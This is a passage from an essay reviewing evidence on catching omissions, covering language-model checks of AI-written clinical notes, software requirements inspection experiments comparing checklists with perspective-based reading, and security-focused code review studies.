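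The pipeline with Gemini as its judge caught 22.1% and Gemini alone caught 16.5% on a subset of notes where both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With a better model, the list may therefore improve detection by only a few percentage points, though it also names the missing fact. Even Gemini's paired score was much lower for omissions (0.683) than for commissions (0.961).

Another concern is that the pipeline may have done well because it resembles the test, since Fox and colleagues built the test by listing facts from transcripts and the pipeline looks for omissions in the same way. They reply that the 62-fact method did as well with different prompts and a different model extracting the facts, and that the procedure behind the test recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed by hand for scripted consultations. A physician also examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of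 the eight designs disagreed, without knowing which system had produced which result, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on one set of prompts, but they are weaker evidence that doctors would call the planted gaps omissions. The 62-fact method also starts from a list of facts in the transcript, and the physician was Fox, who designed the study. In a separate blind check of ten facts that had triggered the rule, Fox graded only one as critical at first, and six after reconsidering with more context, though all ten seemed clinically relevant. No clinician outside the team has judged the verdicts.

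### Why models have trouble with gaps

Fox and colleagues take their explanation from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The models had the full original to compare with and didn't have to judge what was important, but the best one averaged only 71.2% on a measure that combines the share of missing lines found with the share of answers that were right. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested this way scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

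The researchers suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to other parts. A removed line leaves nothing in the copy for attention to connect with. Their finding that scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a marker in place of each removed line supports this explanation. However, the marker also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help even if the cause were something else. A hospital couldn't use such markers, because it would have to know where the gaps were before it could mark them. A presence check avoids this problem by giving the model the fact to search for.

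The models tested in *AbsenceBench* are now old, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones on the same test. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a different task, reviewing answer keys. An answer key lists all the acceptable answers to a question, such as every word with a given meaning. The researchers added two wrong words to some keys, deleted two right words from others and left the rest intact. They then asked models which words to remove or add.

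Two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the planted additions but only 10% and 15% of the deletions. A larger model, with 72 billion, found 38% of the deletions, partly by suggesting far more words. It also proposed 5.5 unnecessary additions to each intact key on average, up from about one.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.1, a more capable model, an easier version with 15 words and a simple rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. The model only had to check the words one at a time. It caught 94% of the additions and 64% of the deletions, but it also suggested removals for 64% of the intact keys and additions for 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues found that net detection was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for deletions, and the 9 could be due to chance.

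Subtracting false alarms is rather harsh, because a catch counted only if the model named the planted word, while any unnecessary change counted as a false alarm. But the subtraction applies equally to additions and deletions, so the difference between them is still informative.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference much as psychologists explain it in people, saying that a reviewer has to think of a missing word before asking whether it belongs on the key. They add that repeated review can make the imbalance worse. If each round only removes wrong entries, the key becomes more accurate without becoming more complete.

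Models also struggled to write complete keys themselves. For keys defined by a simple rule, switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.67 to 0.98 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96. Reasoning probably helped because it let the models apply the rule to each word in turn, which amounts to a series of presence checks. It was less reliable when the models had to write tests for computer programs, a task that, like deciding what belongs in a medical note, has no simple rule to apply. There, reasoning helped Opus 4.8 a lot and GPT-5.1 not at all.

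### Using doctors' choices to build the list

Models are inconsistent when they have to decide for themselves which facts matter. In a study by Fox and colleagues, two models graded the same details without a written standard, and their agreement was 0.18, barely above chance. Two models with a written standard reached 0.66. Another approach is to learn which facts matter from what doctors have included in the past.

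In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used language models to check summaries of hospital stays for missing facts. They collected the notes from 5,000 admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences, and had a language model label whether the doctor's own summary reflected each sentence. They used these labels to train a smaller model to predict which sentences a doctor would include. To check an AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it. A language model then checks whether each sentence's content appears in the summary and flags those it can't find as candidate omissions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

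Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of the 250 candidates meaningful, and both considered 28.4% meaningful. For a version in which a language model judged importance, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%, so learning from doctors' summaries seems to have produced a much better list.

In a typical list of ten candidates, the clinicians agreed that about three were omissions, disagreed about another three and rejected the remaining four. The study included no decoys, such as facts that the summary already covered, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would accept any plausible candidate. Each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have swayed the clinicians. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the system missed, because that would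 have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission. A system trained on doctors' summaries will also tend to overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out.

In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) built a generic checklist from clinicians' comments on a commercial scribe's notes from roughly 22,000 visits. They used a language model to turn the comments into possible yes-or-no questions about one part of the note, the assessment and plan. They then removed duplicates and questions that a model couldn't answer reliably, and kept 25. Most of the authors work at Abridge, which makes an AI scribe.

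Researchers tested the new checklist by damaging 207 good notes in several ways, including deleting sentences and whole sections. On average, scores fell about two and a half times as far on this checklist as on a ten-question checklist that a model wrote without the comments. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred note also tended to score higher on the new checklist, but not on the shorter one.

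Like any generic list, this one can miss particular facts. One example question is whether the note records any medication changes, with reasons, so a note that records only one of two changes might pass. Zhou and colleagues also dropped every question that didn't apply to all visits, so the list omits anything that matters only for some patients. And clinicians can only have complained about omissions they noticed.

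### What a doctor might gain from a list of candidates

With a list of candidate omissions, the doctor can read an entry such as "penicillin reaction: not in the note" and decide whether to add it, instead of rereading the transcript. A flag from the single prompt gives only a score, so the doctor still has to find the problem.

Clinicians may catch more omissions by reading the source, if they have time. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. None of these papers tested whether doctors catch more omissions before signing when they are given a list of possible ones.

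For a rough estimate, suppose a doctor working alone catches 30% of omissions, as in the earlier model, and the pipeline catches 24.6%. If the doctor acts on every correct flag and checks the rest of the note as carefully as before, the two together catch 0.246 + 0.754 × 0.30, or about 47%. If the doctor relies on the flags and stops looking for other omissions, the total drops to 24.6%, which is less than the doctor would catch without the pipeline.

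To do as well as before, the doctor would need to catch only about 7% of the omissions that the pipeline misses. But this calculation assumes that the chance of both the doctor and the pipeline catching an omission is the same for every omission. If the pipeline mostly catches omissions that the doctor would have noticed anyway, the gain will be smaller, and less complacency will be enough to cancel it.

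## Software inspection: checklists compared with perspective-based reading

Checklists for doctors who review AI-written notes remain largely untested, but software engineers have tested checklists on their own documents since the 1990s. Many of their experiments use requirements documents, which are written before the program and describe what it must do. If the document has no rule for a refused payment, the programmer will guess one or forget the case, and the problem may go unnoticed until customers use the program.

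Formal inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, is a way to catch such defects early, which saves money. Software engineers use "defect" for errors of both omission and commission. Bosch Telecom, a German telecommunications equipment maker, estimated that finding and fixing one defect during late testing cost 5,000 marks. In an inspection, an organiser sets the schedule, and each inspector reads the document alone and lists its defects. The inspectors then meet to combine their lists and discard false alarms, and the document's author corrects the remaining defects. The meetings usually reveal few new defects, so the result depends mainly on how the inspectors read.

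### Checklists and scenarios

Most companies either leave inspectors to read as they like, which is ad hoc reading, or give them a checklist. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, used a checklist of 27 questions on a single page. One question was whether the program declares all variables before using them. They describe four shortcomings of checklists in general:

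- People often write the questions from past defects, either their own organisation's or someone else's. Inspectors then pay no attention to kinds of defect that nobody has found before, and may miss whole classes of them.
- There are often too many questions, and few come with instructions on how to answer them.
- Inspectors don't have to record how they reached an answer, so nobody else can repeat the check.
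- Every inspector has to check everything in the document and may get lost in unnecessary detail.

Checklists' reliance on past defects is an especially serious problem for catching omissions. Suppose a company has only written software for parking garages with one entrance, and its checklist is based on past defects involving wrong units and contradictory opening hours. Its first garage with two entrances needs a rule for what happens when two cars arrive at once and one space is left. If the requirements document lacks this rule, no question on the checklist will lead an inspector to notice. The checklist that Zhou and colleagues built from doctors' comments has the same weakness.

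Researchers developed scenario-based reading to overcome these shortcomings. A scenario is a set of instructions for working with the document, with a few questions to answer along the way. In defect-based reading, each inspector's scenario covers one class of defect. In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes an assigned role and produces work suited to it: a tester drafts tests, a designer sketches a design, and a user writes part of a manual. In usage-based reading, inspectors follow a list of the things people will do with the program, starting with the most important.

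### How a missing value stops a tester

*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) gives instructions for an inspector in the role of tester. For each requirement, the inspector writes one or more tests that would show whether the finished program meets it, and answers five questions while doing so. One is whether the document contains all the information needed to identify what to test and how to judge the result. The others concern contradictory requirements, correct values and units, other possible interpretations, and whether the requirement makes sense.

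Take an invented requirement for a cash machine: "The machine shall refuse any withdrawal that would take the customer over the daily limit." Someone reading from top to bottom would probably accept this sentence, which is clear and describes something that cash machines normally do. The tester has to do more with it:

1. The tester plans to try two withdrawals, one exactly at the limit and one slightly above it. The machine should pay out the smaller amount and refuse the larger.
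2. To write down the two amounts, the tester needs to know the limit, but the requirement doesn't give it.
3. The tester searches the rest of the document, finds no figure and can't finish the test.
4. The tester reports the value of the daily limit as an omission.

The tester could see what was missing because the test needed a value that the document didn't give. A test with one withdrawal late in the evening and another early the next morning might also reveal that the document doesn't define when a day begins.

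A reviewer would find the missing figure faster using a checklist with the question "Does every limit have a value?" But someone would have had to think of that question beforehand, whereas the tester's instructions don't mention limits.

An inspector reading as a tester can also miss omissions, because they go through the document one requirement at a time. If the document doesn't mention stolen cards, there is no requirement to write a test for. An inspector drafting the user manual is more likely to notice the gap, since customers will want to know what to do when someone steals their card.

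### The first experiments

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested defect-based reading against a checklist and ad hoc reading. The requirements were written in a formal notation for control systems. Defect-based reading used three scenarios, which covered inconsistent data types, safety properties, and ambiguous or missing information. Inspectors with a scenario did about 35% better than the others, while those with a checklist did no better than ad hoc readers.

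The scenarios helped inspectors find the kind of defect they were looking for without making them worse at finding other kinds. This is encouraging because a narrow task could cause a reviewer to overlook other defects. However, one scenario covered both ambiguity and missing information, so the 35% figure is not specific to omissions.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, later obtained similar results with professionals. Two other experiments, both with students, did not confirm the advantage, possibly because the students had too many new things to learn at once. A meta-analysis of all five experiments, which Laitenberger and his co-authors cite, favoured defect-based reading, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

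Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading with volunteer software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in November 1994 and another 14 in June 1995. Each developer read four requirements documents with seeded defects. Two were generic, describing a cash machine (17 pages, 29 defects) and a parking garage (16 pages, 27 defects). The other two described NASA's own flight software and had 15 defects each.

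On Monday, the developers read one document of each kind by their usual method, which drew on concerns that NASA had built up over the years. On Wednesday, the researchers taught each developer to read as a designer, tester or user, and the developer read the other two documents that way.

The developers worked alone, so the researchers estimated how much a team would find by combining the lists of three developers at a time. They counted each defect once and averaged the results over all possible teams. Each team with assigned roles had one designer, one tester and one user.

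| Run and documents | Usual method | Assigned roles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.07 |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| 1995, generic | 48.2% | 62.4% | below 0.001 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.04 |

To calculate the p-values, the researchers regrouped the developers in every possible way between the two experimental groups and calculated the new method's advantage each time. For the generic documents in 1995, the actual grouping gave the second-largest advantage among the 3,003 possible groupings.

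The researchers treated the 1994 run as a pilot. The developers had worked at their own desks, with telephone calls and other interruptions, and had found the NASA documents too long. The 1995 run took place in a classroom and used shorter NASA documents.

Individual developers improved less than the teams. In 1995 the average developer found 24.6% of the defects in a generic document using the usual method and 32.1% when reading in an assigned role. For the NASA documents the figures were 47.2% and 51.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

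### Why the order matters

All the developers used their usual method first and the new one second, because Basili and colleagues feared that developers who had just learned to read as testers would keep doing so when told to go back to their usual method. They also felt they owed every volunteer the training, so no control group used the usual method on both days. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice, since the developers had already looked for defects in similar documents on Monday before using the new method on Wednesday.

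On Monday the developers used their usual method and read a NASA document first and a generic one second. On Wednesday they used the new method and read a generic document first and a NASA one second. If they got tired during the day, this order also favoured the new method on the generic documents, but it favoured the usual method on the NASA ones.

This may be why the gain in 1995 was 14.2 percentage points on the generic documents but only 6.0 on the NASA ones. If tiredness had the same effect on both, averaging the two gains would cancel it out and leave about ten points. The average would still include any effect of practice.

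*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, a 2015 post on the Shape of Code blog, reanalysed the original data for individual developers. The share of defects they found depended on the kind of document and on whether they read it first or second that day, but the reading method made no noticeable difference. One explanation in the post is that the developers had too little time to change their habits.

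The developers' comments to the researchers fit this explanation. One admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." Basili and colleagues had the impression that experienced developers reverted to their usual approach more often and that less experienced ones followed their role more closely. Years of experience in a role had little relation to how many defects a developer found.

### Experiments that varied the order

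Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich studied 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in 1998, in three runs of 20 developers each. To avoid order effects, they had half of the developers inspect one piece of program code with the checklist and then another in an assigned role, while the other half used the methods in the opposite order.

The two roles were code analyst and tester. The code analyst described what each part of the code did and compared the description with the specification, which sets out what the code should do. The tester made up tests and worked through the code by hand to see what result each would give. The researchers then compared how many defects pairs of developers found.

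The pairs did better with assigned roles in all three runs, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, judging by the published effect sizes. The smallest lead, on its own, could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the combined result is very unlikely to be (p = 0.00002).

| Run | Minutes per developer, checklist | Minutes per developer, assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| First | 115 | 146 |
| Second | 119 | 133 |
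| Third | 168 | 151 |

Only the difference in the first run was statistically significant. Across the three runs, pairs with assigned roles took less time per defect, because they found more defects and spent less time per defect in meetings. Laitenberger and colleagues think the meetings were shorter because developers who had worked with the code understood it better and could explain their findings more easily.

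However, when asked which method was easiest to use, 34 of the 60 developers chose the checklist, 13 chose their everyday way of reading and 11 chose the assigned role.

Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, ran a similar experiment with 18 practitioners on a training course. They inspected design diagrams for an online quiz and a sales system, with about 20 defects in each. Teams of three found 58% of the defects with assigned roles and 43% with a checklist. Finding a defect took an average of 56 minutes of work with roles and 132 with the checklist, including the meeting. There were only six teams, but the differences were statistically significant.

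The two experiments also show that it is much easier to verify that inspectors have worked in a role than that they have followed a checklist. In both, the researchers could look at the tests and descriptions that the inspectors had produced, and even an unfinished test is much better evidence of a check than a ticked box. In the design experiment, they also put a box beside each checklist question. In most cases the inspectors ticked every box, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had made the checks, which is the problem of execution in the earlier model.

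Neither experiment had a group that read without any aid, so they can't show whether the checklist was better than nothing. They also don't show how many of the extra defects were omissions. In the design experiment, readers in the implementer role had to check that the diagrams contained everything a programmer would need, which is close to searching for omissions. But the reported detection rates count incomplete, incorrect and inconsistent parts of the design together.

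### A result in favour of checklists

Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, found almost no difference in detection rates between the two methods among 59 third-year students at Osaka University. Each student inspected design diagrams with 15 planted defects. Of the 59, 21 used a checklist of 20 questions and 38 took the role of user, designer or implementer. On average, students found 70% of the defects with the checklist and 69% with a role.

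The two percentages are apparently shares of different totals. The checklist students inspected all the diagrams, while the others inspected only those that mattered for their role. On average, a checklist student took 63 minutes, or about 6 minutes per defect, which implies about ten defects. A student with a role took 51 minutes, or about 10 minutes per defect, which implies about five. The 69% therefore seems to be a share of the defects in the diagrams that the student saw, rather than of all 15.

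When the researchers combined the students into imaginary teams of three, the checklist teams did better in every comparison where the difference was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since all three members of a checklist team had read every diagram. The result is a reason not to divide a document so strictly that only one person sees each part.

The checklist students may also have had some of the benefit of a role. A week earlier, all the students had drawn some diagrams from the requirements of the system they were going to inspect, so they had already thought about what such diagrams should contain.

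The experiment can't show which method is better for finding omissions, because the researchers grouped omissions with unnecessary information, which is nearly the opposite mistake. The students also reported some defects that weren't real, but the researchers left these out of the analysis, so there is no false-alarm rate for either method.

### The only separate count of omissions

Among these comparisons of checklists with assigned roles, only one pair of experiments reports omissions separately. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004), in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, repeated the NASA experiment at two Brazilian universities, with 18 undergraduates at each. They used the cash machine and parking garage documents and replaced the usual method with a checklist. By then, the lists of known defects had grown to 37 and 32, and 26 of these 69 defects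 were omissions.

The average student found 11.7% of the defects with the checklist and 13.8% in an assigned role, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are far below those at NASA. Few of the students had much work experience, and they were reading in a foreign language.

The results look different when omissions are counted separately. Over the two experiments, 18 students read each document with each method. With 26 omissions, this gave the students 468 chances to report an omission with each method, and with 43 other defects it gave them 774 chances to report one of those. Adding up the published figures gives these totals:

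| | Checklist | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions reported, of 468 chances | 34 (7.3%) | 57 (12.2%) |
| Other defects reported, of 774 chances | 109 (14.1%) | 113 (14.6%) |
| Different omissions reported by at least one student, of 26 | 15 | 15 |

Students using the checklist were only about half as likely to find an omission as another kind of defect. The gap almost disappeared when they read in an assigned role. They correctly reported 27 more defects in their roles than with the checklist, and 23 of these were omissions. Students did better at finding omissions in their roles than with the checklist for both documents at both universities.

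This result fits the idea that building something from a document makes its gaps visible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did not test the difference in omissions for statistical significance, and they say they have too little data on types of defect to draw definite conclusions. As at NASA, everyone used the assigned role second, so practice may explain the improvement. Practice would presumably have helped people find other defects too, and detection of those hardly improved, but people may learn to look for omissions more slowly than for visible mistakes.

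The assigned roles made each student more likely to find an omission, but the bottom row of the table shows that the students as a group didn't find more distinct omissions. With either method, 18 people read each document and nobody found 11 of the 26 omissions. Having more people read in the same way may therefore do little to catch the omissions that are hardest to find.

### Whether different roles find different defects

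The case for using several roles in a team assumes that each role reveals different defects. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested this with 30 graduate students, ten each in the roles of user, tester and designer. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them or which ones they were. The researchers suggest that a team with several roles may not find more defects than a team with only one.

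A rough calculation from the NASA results supports the same conclusion. If three developers work independently and each finds 24.6% of the defects, together they would find 1 − 0.754³, or about 57%. At 32.1% each, they would find about 69%. The improvement in individual reading would therefore raise the team's result by about 12 points even if the roles did nothing to reduce overlap, and the actual increase was 14 points. Both actual team results were lower than calculated because some defects are easy to find and several people find them.

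The Brazilian figures for omissions don't show a best role either. Designers reported omissions 20 times, testers 19 times and users 18 times. The designers found 11 different omissions, the users 10 and the testers seven. The testers' lower count would fit their role's tendency to overlook requirements that are missing altogether, but with six students per role and document, it could easily be chance.

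If most of the benefit comes from having something to build rather than from dividing the work among several roles, one person could get much of it. This matters for AI-written notes, which usually have a single reviewer.

Usage-based reading changes the order in which inspectors look for defects. Inspectors receive use cases, ranked by importance, that briefly describe how someone will use the program. They follow each one through the document and check whether it would work. Unlike inspectors with an assigned role, they don't have to produce a test or a design.

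Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin (2003), in *An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading*, found that reviewers detected more of the defects that matter most to users, and detected them faster, with usage-based reading than with a checklist. That may be more useful to a reviewer who is short of time than a higher total number of defects. However, the main result concerns how serious the defects were, not whether they were omissions.

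### What the combined evidence shows

Individual experiments disagree about whether assigning roles to readers helps. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis and found no clear benefit from assigned roles. On requirements documents, teams with assigned roles found more defects than teams that read ad hoc, but fewer than teams with checklists. Sabaliauskaite and her co-authors cite another comparison, of 21 sets of results from requirements inspections and ten from code inspections, in which checklists also did best.

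These findings are hard to reconcile with Porter and colleagues' result that a checklist was no better than ad hoc reading. Part of the explanation may be that the checklists differed, since a list with better questions leaves less room for another method to improve on it. At Bosch, the researchers compiled a generic list from existing checklists and books about the programming language. In Osaka, the researchers knew the usual criticisms of checklists, tried to avoid them, and wrote their list for the kind of diagrams the students had to inspect.

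Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias: results seemed to depend on who had run the experiment. The studies described here show a similar pattern. Laitenberger, who led the two experiments with the clearest advantage for assigned roles, also co-wrote the NASA paper, and Basili co-wrote the Brazilian one. The Osaka team and Regnell's team at Lund University in Sweden had no authors in common with the NASA paper, and neither found an advantage. This pattern could arise without anyone distorting the results, because people who know a method well may teach it better, or write better scenarios for it than checklists to compare it with.

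None of the experiments followed inspectors for months. Participants used each method on one or two documents, usually within a day or so of learning it, and they knew that researchers would count what they found. Basili and colleagues proposed adding a third or fourth day to see whether people got better at reading in a role, but even that would show little about how people use the method once it becomes routine. The answers at Bosch are some cause for concern, because people may well abandon a method they find harder than a checklist.

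In *Evaluation of a Perspective Based Review Method Applied in an Industrial Setting*, Berling and Runeson (2003) compared reviews from a tester's perspective with the checklist reviews that a real software project had used earlier. They also looked at how many faults in the system related to knowledge of the requirements. This is a more realistic test than a classroom comparison, but because the checklist came first, the people on the project had more time to get to know the system before the new method was introduced.

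### Using a role to review an AI-written note

The inspectors in these experiments had much more time than a doctor, who usually has only minutes for a note. At Bosch they spent about two hours or more on a few hundred lines of code. A doctor could therefore do only a very small task with the note, such as drafting instructions for the colleague who will see the patient next. If the draft needs the date of a blood test and the note doesn't give one, the doctor will notice the omission.

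A doctor who has just seen the patient may remember the date of the blood test and write it into the instructions without noticing that the note leaves it out. Software testers mostly avoid this problem because, if a detail such as the daily limit is missing from the document, they usually have no other way of knowing it. The method would probably work better for doctors if they had to copy each detail from the note, or if a colleague who had not heard the consultation did the task.

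## Code review: a one-line instruction compared with a security checklist

Most software companies have replaced formal inspections with a lighter process. A programmer submits a finished change through an online tool, which shows a colleague the old and new code side by side. The colleague reads the change when convenient, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for corrections. There is no meeting and usually no set way of reading. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), a study that observed expert reviewers at work, describes their strategies as opportunistic, which roughly means that they decide what to read next based on what they find in the code.

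Suppose a programmer at an online shop writes new code for the order form that multiplies the quantity a customer enters by the price and charges the total. Every line is correct, but the programmer left out a check that the quantity is above zero, so a customer who enters −3 gets a negative bill. Programmers call this kind of check input validation. The review tool highlights the lines that were added or changed, so it doesn't show the reviewer that a check is missing. Running the program won't reveal the problem either, unless someone enters a quantity of zero or less.

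Reviewers also spend much of their effort on matters such as structure and documentation. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 15% of the corrections from code review affected how the program worked.

### An experiment with four groups

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of directing reviewers' attention to vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. Of the 150 online participants, 71% had at least three years of professional experience, and about two-thirds reviewed code daily. They all reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users of a web service and contained two planted vulnerabilities. When a certain database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5,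 an old method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth had the same instruction as the second, plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions adapted from a widely used security list, and the other's had seven questions chosen for this change. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws, and the software warned participants who left questions unanswered.

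| Group | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%. Braz and colleagues say that reviewers given the instruction were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure compares odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it). The detection rate rose a little over fourfold, which is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of text.

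Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference beyond the instruction, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the MD5 flaw, the shorter list did seven percentage points better than the instruction alone, with a margin of error of about 21 points.

No group had a checklist without the instruction. Security questions also prompt reviewers to think about security, so a checklist alone might have worked about as well as the instruction. The researchers did not report false alarms. Reviewers told to look for vulnerabilities may report more problems, whether real or not, as a language model did when it was told to look for missing content.

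The main limitation for omissions is that both planted flaws were wrong code, not missing checks. A suspicious reviewer could point to the line that logged the password and the line that named MD5. A reviewer checking the order form for security problems would still have to think of negative quantities. The instruction might therefore help less with a missing check, and a question such as "Does the program check every value that users enter?" might help more, but Braz and colleagues did not test this.

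An earlier experiment, which Braz and others published in 2021, is closer to the problem because it concerned improper input validation. Many developers missed the flaw when they first reviewed the code. The researchers then told them the code had a vulnerability, and a significant portion of those who had missed it found it on a second look. But no control group took a second look without the warning, so some of the improvement may come from reading the code twice. The warned developers also knew there was something to find, which reviewers rarely know in practice.

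### Why the checklists may have added so little

The simplest explanation is that the instruction changed what reviewers were trying to do. When Braz and colleagues asked uninstructed reviewers why they had missed the logged password, most often they said they had focused on something other than security. Three said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging sensitive data. The reviewers gave these explanations after being told about the flaws, so they may partly have been making excuses.

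Experiments on writing code give this explanation mixed support. Braz and colleagues cite one by Naiakshina and colleagues in which half of the 40 students were explicitly asked for a secure solution. Twelve of those 20 gave stored passwords some protection, and none of the other 20 did. But in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), none of the 44 professional developers wrote a fully secure program, although they knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Few considered security when using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

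Another explanation is that the checklists repeated what many reviewers already knew. Among those who had a checklist and found the MD5 flaw, the most common reason for calling the list unhelpful was that they already knew about the problem. A checklist also does little for a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to answer it. One participant considered MD5 a good choice, so drawing attention to it didn't help. In the earlier model's terms, the lists had full coverage of the planted flaws, but judgement failed. Execution sometimes failed too, because a few people read the list only after the review or ignored it.

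The lists did help some reviewers. Of the 76 who had one, 32 found it useful, and several said they went back to the logging code because of it. This help may have been too rare to show up in the totals, or the lists may have distracted other reviewers enough to offset it.

A checklist could plausibly distract reviewers because code review is demanding. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarises research suggesting that code review often exceeds working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind at once. But if the list's length were the main problem, the seven questions should have done clearly better than the 22, and they didn't.

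Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues measured this mental effort in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022). They registered their design before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Their 67 participants were developers at an outsourcing company in India, and most did not regularly review code. Each reviewed three changes to a text editor, one small and two large, containing 22 defects in total.

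One group read the code ad hoc, another used a checklist of 18 questions, and a third used software that guided them through the same checklist. The software took reviewers through the code one piece at a time, showed only the relevant questions, and required them to mark each question as checked before moving on.

| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
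| Defects found, large change A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, large change B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Average time for all three reviews | 51 min | 52 min | 82 min |

On each change, at least half of the reviewers found nothing, so the experiment could hardly show which method was best. The guided checklist's lead on the small change was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and review time. Reviewers using the ordinary checklist found more defects per hour on large change B, but with this many comparisons, a few apparent differences would arise by chance.

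The results on mental effort don't support the idea that a list overloads reviewers. After large change B, the checklist group rated their effort and the difficulty of the task at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 in the ad hoc group. Lower effort may have a downside, because on the small change, reviewers who reported more mental effort found more defects. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that these reviewers had to put in effort to find anything, so a list that makes the work feel easier could also make people try less hard.

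### Two student experiments with opposite results

Oladele and Adedayo (2013), in *On Empirical Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Adhoc Reading for Code Inspection*, found a much larger benefit. Seventeen computer science students in Nigeria looked for 15 seeded errors in 99 lines of Java that did matrix calculations. The eight students with a checklist found about 11 errors each in an average of 42.5 minutes, while the nine without one found about four in 69 minutes. The checklist group also reported about three false alarms per student, compared with six in the other group.

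The students all knew their task was to find errors, so the checklist must have given its users more than a goal, unless the two groups differed in ability. Oladele and Adedayo do not explain how they formed the groups, and they do not print the checklist. If its questions closely matched the planted errors, it would have worked almost like an answer key. All 15 errors were mistakes in logic, syntax or numbers, and the results do not separate missing code from wrong code.

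Four years earlier, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) had run a similar experiment online with 20 students at another Nigerian university (*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*). They reported that ad hoc readers found about 43% of the 18 seeded errors and checklist readers about 35%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

That test compared only four averages per group, one for each size of imaginary team. The individual scores, which the paper also lists, average 46% without the checklist and 33% with it. An ordinary t-test on those 20 scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the checklist group's worse result was probably not just chance.

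Both experiments used beginners and similar programs, so inexperience alone can't explain why a checklist seemed to help in one and hurt in the other. In both, students with a checklist finished sooner, perhaps because reaching the end of a list feels like finishing the review. Stopping early does little harm unless the list leaves out many of the errors.

### Checklists for AI-generated code

AI-written code often lacks necessary checks. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an audit of web application code from five AI assistants, which found shortcomings mainly in input validation, login and session handling, and security headers. Some gaps start with the prompt. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) reports that developers often forget to include requirements, and that the tools sometimes ignore the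 ones they do include.

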